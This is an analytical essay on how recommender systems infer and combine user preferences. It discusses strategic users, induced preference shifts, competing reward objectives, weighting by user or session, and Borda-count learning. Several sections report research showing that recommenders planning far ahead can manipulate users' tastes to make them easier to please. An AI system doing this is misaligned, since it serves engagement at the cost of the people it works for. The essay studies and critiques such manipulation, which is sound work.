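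One of their examples is a cat video. Suppose watching it is worth 1 to a user, but she believes it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.2 each, instead of varied videos worth 0.5 each. Watching is worth 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 in total, and skipping is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. With only two recommendations to come, watching would be worth 1.4 and skipping 1, so she would watch. Her logged choices would suggest different preferences in the two cases, although her tastes are the same. Her choice depends on her belief about the algorithm even if the belief is false.

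Cen and colleagues tested this with a music player they built. They analyzed data from 657 participants, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest understood that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and some read nothing about how it worked. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences in how songs were chosen could not explain differences between the groups.

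Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who thought listening time mattered. The prospect of personal recommendations also changed almost every behaviour measured. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so they wouldn't get too many of them, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

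Obedience might explain part of this, since telling people that an algorithm tracks their likes is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues argue that it can't be the main explanation. Their best evidence is that promising recommendations changed behaviour without hinting at which buttons to press. But strategic users should respond more to information about the algorithm when they expect recommendations in return, and they found no significant interaction between the two treatments. Obedience could explain this, and so could habit, if people who train their own apps do so everywhere.

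Because users can behave strategically, data collected under one algorithm may not predict their behaviour under another. Once X had published its new weights, for example, anyone could learn how heavily copying a link counted. A user who wanted more posts from a favourite author could start copying links to that author's posts with no intention of sharing them. X's log would then show an apparent surge in her interest that was caused by publishing the weights.

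### Predicting how a feed would shift tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before launching a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to show, a platform should predict how the policy would change users' preferences.

As in matrix factorisation, an item's value to a user is the dot product uₜ · x of her preference vector and the item's vector, but here her preferences uₜ can change over time. A neural network is trained on records of what users saw and chose. It estimates a user's current preferences from her history and uses them to predict her next choice. To test a new policy, the network simulates her choice from the items the policy would show, adds the simulated choice to her history, and repeats the process.

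The method has to assume a rule for how preferences produce choices, so it also has Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A platform can check the predicted choices but not the preferences behind them.

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define which changes are harmful. Instead, they name a few "safe shifts" and treat anything far from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other is the change that would occur if a recommender showed her items at random, which they call the natural shift. Writing sₜ for her preferences under a safe shift, the distance between the two is

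D = Σ E[uₜ · xₜ − sₜ · xₜ]

where E denotes an average over possible outcomes, xₜ is the item she chooses under the new policy and uₜ is what she has come to prefer under it. A large distance means that she values what she gets mainly because the policy has changed her.

The penalised recommender maximises

Σ E[uₜ · xₜ + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(nₜ · xₜ)]

where nₜ stands for her preferences under the natural shift, and ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the safe shifts count. In the experiments, all three terms have equal weight. This is the same as taking engagement and subtracting a third of the distance from each safe shift, apart from a constant factor.

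The penalty can reverse a decision. In an invented example, a user starts with preferences of 0.3 for comedy and 0.6 for nature. Random recommendations would raise the comedy preference to 0.4 and leave the nature preference at 0.6.

| Policy | Preferences it produces (comedy, nature) | Value by those preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
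| Only comedy | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Only nature | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Engagement alone favours comedy, because the policy has created a comedy fan and then satisfied her. The penalised objective favours nature.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. They compared a recommender that maximised the next response with two that maximised engagement over a longer period, one of them with the penalty:

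| Total engagement, judged by | Next response | Long term | Long term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had a slightly negative value when measured by the users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement by about 30%. These figures come from recommenders trained with full access to the simulated users. When the network learned from records how preferences change, it estimated the long-term recommender's total across the three measures at 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. It still correctly ranked the penalised version higher.

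The simulation is set up so that a recommender benefits from manipulating users. Users with certain tastes are more predictable, so the recommender does better by shifting users towards those tastes, and users tend to adopt preferences that are easy to satisfy. The results therefore show that the method can detect this kind of manipulation, but they don't show that real feeds engage in it.

The safe shifts are also debatable. A random feed still reflects what is in the catalogue, so if most of an app's videos are comedy, the "natural" user sees mostly comedy. And the penalty would discourage an app from introducing someone to jazz that she would come to love but never have found at random. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

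### How much real tastes move

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. A sceptic could also argue that tastes are hard to change, because people bring preferences from the rest of their lives and notice when a recommendation disappoints them.

A field experiment on film rentals gives the sceptic some support. In *Culling the Herd*, 22,043 users rented films from a menu over 24 weeks from July 2012, at prices from $1.30 to $5.20. The researchers manipulated how popular films appeared to be. Moving a film up one rank raised its weekly sales by 4% on average. But an artificial head start made no significant difference to a film's long-run results, as it should have if early popularity had fed on itself. The loop corrected itself, perhaps because users had other ways to find out whether a film was good.

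However, the experiment measured sales of particular films, not users' tastes. They could have come to like thrillers more while each thriller's sales returned to normal. They also had to pay for every film, so they had more reason to check its quality than people scrolling a free feed do.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences through interaction, so designers should govern how a system changes what people want instead of treating their wants as a fixed target. They say YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, but cite no source. Their evidence from psychology is more useful. After people choose between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their preferences were already weak or uncertain. A feed might therefore have little effect on a lifelong football fan but more on somebody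 who has just discovered beekeeping.

The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how large such effects are on a real platform. The phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues provides closer evidence, because part of the reduction in use lasted after the payments ended, but it measured how long people use apps, not which items they like.

A direct test would be to give random groups different feeds for several months, then offer everyone the same choices with the same information about each. With one choice per person, it would take about 40,000 people in each group to detect a difference between 51% of one group picking comedy and 50% of the other. A large platform could easily run this test, but outside researchers rarely could. Small studies that find no change in taste are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't occur. However, the possibility of a small effect doesn't justify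 assuming that a large one has gone unnoticed.

### Which self should judge

Even if a platform could measure how tastes change, it would still have to decide which tastes to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this choice by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind she could come to have. A state of mind includes beliefs, emotions and preferences.

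Consider an invented user over two weeks. She starts out liking science videos and disliking celebrity gossip, but a week of gossip would turn her into a fan. Each week's feed has these values:

| Feed | By her initial preferences | By a gossip fan's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 1 | −3 |
| Gossip | −2 | 5 |
| No recommendations | 0 | 0 |

By her initial preferences, two weeks of science are worth 2 and two weeks of gossip are worth −4. By a fan's preferences, the same policies are worth −6 and 10. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases:

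| Objective | Whose preferences count | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each week, the ones she has that week | Gossip (−2 + 5 = 3, against 2 for science) | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with, for both weeks | Gossip (10, against 2) | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The ones she starts with | Science | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
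| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the system | Science | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system must leave her preferences on their natural course | Science | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the next item only | Science | Misses harm that appears later |
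| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose the correct set |
| ParetoUD | All the ones she could come to have | No recommendations | Can rule out every useful system |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. In the example, choosing gossip loses 3 in the first week and gains 4 in every later week, so it becomes more attractive the further ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a user if the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could.

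Planning only for the next item doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for this reason.

Optimizing initial reward can still lead a system to change the user, even though changing her preferences does not change the standard for judging outcomes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

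ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious objective. It allows only policies that every possible version of the user would rank at least as high as having no system, and picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. In the example, the initial user would reject gossip and the gossip fan she could become would reject science, so only an empty feed remains. The gossip fan's preferences rule out science even though the user will develop them only if the system changes her.

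The numbers don't determine which objective is right. If the science videos were junk television, and the gossip were exercise videos that the user hates at first and is later grateful for, every number would stay the same, but most people would now want the system to change her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that the right standard sometimes can't be identified from the formal structure of a case. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that any of them fails often.

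Choosing a person's reflective preference as the standard is a case of privileged reward. It avoids rewarding a system simply for making her easy to please, but the feed may have helped produce the state of mind in which she deliberates. Carroll and colleagues also concede that their model can't directly express preferences about being influenced, which often matter to people in such cases. For example, the gossip fan might enjoy every video but resent how she became a fan.

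After another year of the same feed, the woman who watches clips in bed may stop wishing she had gone to sleep at midnight. A survey the next morning would record this as an improvement. The year has gone well by her new preferences but badly by her original ones. She may have learned to enjoy her evenings without guilt, or she may have got used to being tired, and her answers could be the same in both cases.

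## From individual users to a whole population

A platform can show every user different posts, but some of its decisions apply to everyone. It has to pick a default feed, set the weights in its ranking score and decide whether to launch a change it has tested. Even with a perfect estimate of what each person wants, it would need a rule for combining the estimates, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions.

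### Counting users or sessions

Suppose 100 people try two feeds. Ten of them have 100 sessions each and prefer feed A. The other ninety have 5 sessions each and prefer feed B.

| Unit counted | For feed A | For feed B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 90 | B, with 90% |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 450 | A, with 69% |

Counting users makes sense for choosing a default that suits most people, while counting sessions shows how a typical session goes. If the platform can let people choose their own feed, it needs neither count, because all 100 users can have the feed they prefer.

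An average per user may still give more weight to people with more sessions. Suppose 10 heavy users have 100 sessions each and 90 light users have 5 each. Compared with feed B, feed A makes each session one point better for the heavy users and one point worse for the light ones. If we total each person's session scores and divide by the number of people, feed A comes out ahead by (10 × 100 − 90 × 5)/100 = 5.5 points. If we first average each person's sessions, the difference is (10 × 1 − 90 × 1)/100 = −0.8 points, so feed B comes out ahead.

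The unit of averaging also matters within one person's record. If the woman who watches clips in bed watches thirty on a night she regrets and five on a night she stops as planned, an average per clip gives the regretted night six times the weight of the other.

Platform tests often over-represent heavy users, because a test includes only people who visit while it runs. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 users who visit daily and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would reach about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users.

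Running the test longer helps, but slowly if many people visit very rarely. If users' chances of visiting on a given day are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a test of k days reaches k/(k + 1) of them, which is half after one day and 93% after two weeks. In a simulation with this mix of users, a two-week test overstated the average effect of a change by about 7%. A correction that recalculates the result with each day left out in turn removed nearly all of this error. But the correction assumes the change doesn't affect how often people visit and that users don't influence one another, and both assumptions are doubtful for a social media feed.

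According to the same paper, the most common type of metric adds up each user's results over the whole test, so frequent visitors also count for more once they are in the test. A company that sells advertising may be content with this weighting. The polling company YouGov found that 47% of heavy social media users in the United States discover products through social media or website ads, compared with 40% of light users.

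### Who prefers a chronological feed

Heavy and light users disagree about feeds. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* describes a poll, apparently released by late August 2026, in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

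Weighting these answers by use might still not put the algorithm ahead. Suppose the heaviest users were 28% of respondents, the share of American social media users YouGov elsewhere classes as heavy, perhaps by a different definition. Everyone else must then have favoured chronological feeds by about 49% to 19%. The algorithm would come out ahead only if the heaviest users used social media, on average, about 13 times as much as everyone else.

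Age may explain part of the disagreement. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) reports that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, and YouGov's heavy users tend to be younger. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. Sky TG24 suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. People who already like algorithmic feeds may also use them more, and a single poll can't separate these explanations.

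Weighting by use also gives the most influence to the heaviest users, who may wish they used the platform less. According to YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies*, 46% of British users want to cut down on social media, compared with 67% of those who spend three hours or more a day on it.

Asking people to choose between two kinds of feed also doesn't show how strongly they feel. In another survey, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 76% of respondents rated a chronological display as good and 48% rated an algorithmic one as good, so at least 24% rated both as good. Some of these people would presumably barely notice if a platform changed its default.

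Behaviour seems to contradict the polls. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which chronological feeds reduced the time consenting users spent on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. If time spent measures value, the chronological feeds left these users worse off. But people may want a chronological feed partly because it is easier to leave.

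People in the experiment also saw particular posts, whereas people answering a poll consider a general principle. Chronological feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Someone could sincerely prefer chronological order and still dislike the posts it showed her.

A newer experiment on X measured the effect separately for people who started with each kind of feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. That split doesn't show how many preferred each feed, because the algorithmic feed was the default and, as with the pension plan, some people would have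 kept whichever option was the default.

| Feed before the experiment | Change tested | Effect on engagement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Switching to the algorithm | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) |
| Algorithmic | Switching to chronological order | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |

Weighting the two effects by group size suggests that the algorithm raises engagement by about 0.08 standard deviations for the average participant. If the groups really differ, this average describes neither of them well. They may not differ, because the ranges in brackets overlap after accounting for the direction of the switch. Neither switch had a significant effect on people's well-being.

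The experiment also gives reason to doubt that a chronological feed is a neutral baseline, because the algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and those users kept following the activists after switching it off.

### One model for people who differ

A platform also combines preferences whenever it fits one model to many people's answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the rule this amounts to when the answers are comparisons, as when Facebook asked people which of two posts they would rather see. They were mainly concerned with chatbots trained on human feedback, but the mathematics is the same for posts.

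The standard model gives each item a single score and assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people usually pick the higher-scoring item but make random errors.

In practice, the answers also depend on things the model doesn't receive as inputs, such as who is answering, what mood she is in or what day it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the model ranks items by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting:

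Borda count of a = the average, over all items b, of the share of answers that prefer a to b

The reason is fairly simple. Fitting the model adjusts each item's score until the item's predicted average win rate matches the one in the data. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the field, so the scores must put items in the same order as their actual win rates. (The paper's version includes a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

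Win rates don't measure how strongly users prefer one option to another. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point from seeing it, while the other 20% gain 20 points, showing the information is worth an average of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points per user. But users prefer not to see it in 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

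With only two options, the Borda count is simply a majority vote. With three, it can depart from both the majority and average utility, as in this invented case:

| | Value to 60% of users | Value to the other 40% | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 60% |
| Documentary | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Quiz show | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 20% |

The clip has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60% to 40%. The documentary loses to the clip but beats the quiz show in every comparison. Its win rate is therefore (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%, and the model ranks it first. If the platform removed the quiz show, the clip would move to the top, even though nobody's opinion of the clip or the documentary had changed.

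There is a case for putting the documentary first, since everyone gets something from it, whereas the clip is worthless to 40% of users. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that average utility can give too much influence to a few people with extreme preferences. But a platform using the standard model may adopt the Borda count without considering any alternative.

The rule also rewards dishonest answers. If the 60% who like the clip claimed to prefer the quiz show to the documentary, the documentary's win rate would drop to 40%, the quiz show's would rise to 50%, and the clip would come first with 60%. Users who already skip videos to train their feeds might well learn to do this.

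The Borda ranking matches average utility when people's differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every item. That assumption is least plausible for items that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many are collected. Comparisons show which item each person prefers, but not whether one person's preference is stronger than another's.

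Giving each user their own vector, as matrix factorisation does, removes some of the hidden context because the model's predictions can then depend on who is answering. Mood and time of night remain hidden. If the comparisons come from logs, heavy users supply more of them, so each win rate becomes an average over sessions rather than over users.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that estimates a distribution of values for each item instead of a single score. They also calculate the share of the variation in value that comes from the items themselves. In the table this share is about 30%, and the rest depends on who is watching. When they trained the model on chatbot ratings, the share was 89% for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labels. The model can therefore detect that raters applied different standards, although its estimates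 of the spread depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

All these methods combine preferences about what each person does, assuming everyone else behaves as before. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram experiment has this limitation, because changing everyone's feed could also change what people post. People may also have preferences about whether others use a platform at all.

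Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured such preferences among American college students. They asked how much money students would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, or would pay to have everyone taking part at their university give it up. The answers had consequences, since the researchers later drew a price at random and made a real offer to some students whose answers implied that they would accept it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the study of more than 1,000 students, give these averages:

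| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants when the other participants are also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave, including herself | $24 | $6 |
| What a student would pay for everyone to leave, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user, but the average user would also pay $24 for their whole campus to go without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. By contrast, only 5% of respondents would have preferred to live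 without a maps app.

Records of individual choices could not reveal the trap. If we set the value of using TikTok while others use it at $0, then for the average user, staying off it alone is worth −$55 and a campus without TikTok is worth +$24. She opens the app because $0 is better than −$55. She would do the same if a campus without TikTok were worth −$100 to her, since she is never offered that option. A test that takes the app away from randomly chosen individuals has the same limitation, and a model that infers value from return visits would classify her as satisfied.

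It is less certain how many people are trapped than how the trap works. In the payment questions, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% put a negative value on it and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the two kinds of answer are highly correlated across individuals, but they give different estimates of how many people feel trapped. The study also covers only students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do. And a student may pay to remove TikTok partly because she disapproves of how her classmates spend their time, so her payment may reflect what she wants for them as well as for herself.

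### What a population estimate should report

Anyone estimating what "users" want should state whose preferences are included and whether people were choosing for themselves or for everyone. Leaving out non-users nearly halves the amount the average student would pay to remove TikTok. It is also easy to leave out people who ignore surveys or rarely visit, and weighting for non-response corrects only for recorded differences.

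Platforms should be equally open about the weights they use. A platform can report its results weighted by user and by session, and say which one it used to make its decision. If it fitted one model to everybody's comparisons, it should say that the ranking reflects average win rates, not average benefit. Weighting by dollars is also a choice, and it favors a student with more money because she can offer more to get what she wants.

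Finally, a report should give the spread of users' preferences as well as the average. The average Instagram user would pay $6 to remove it from campus, but fewer than half of users put a negative value on it, so the people who wanted it gone must have felt more strongly than those who wanted to keep it. The average alone would suggest that most users wanted Instagram gone, while the majority view alone would hide how strongly the minority felt. The spread can also show whether to give everyone the same default feed. When 46% of people prefer one order and 26% the other, a switch that remembers each user's choice would serve more of them than either default.
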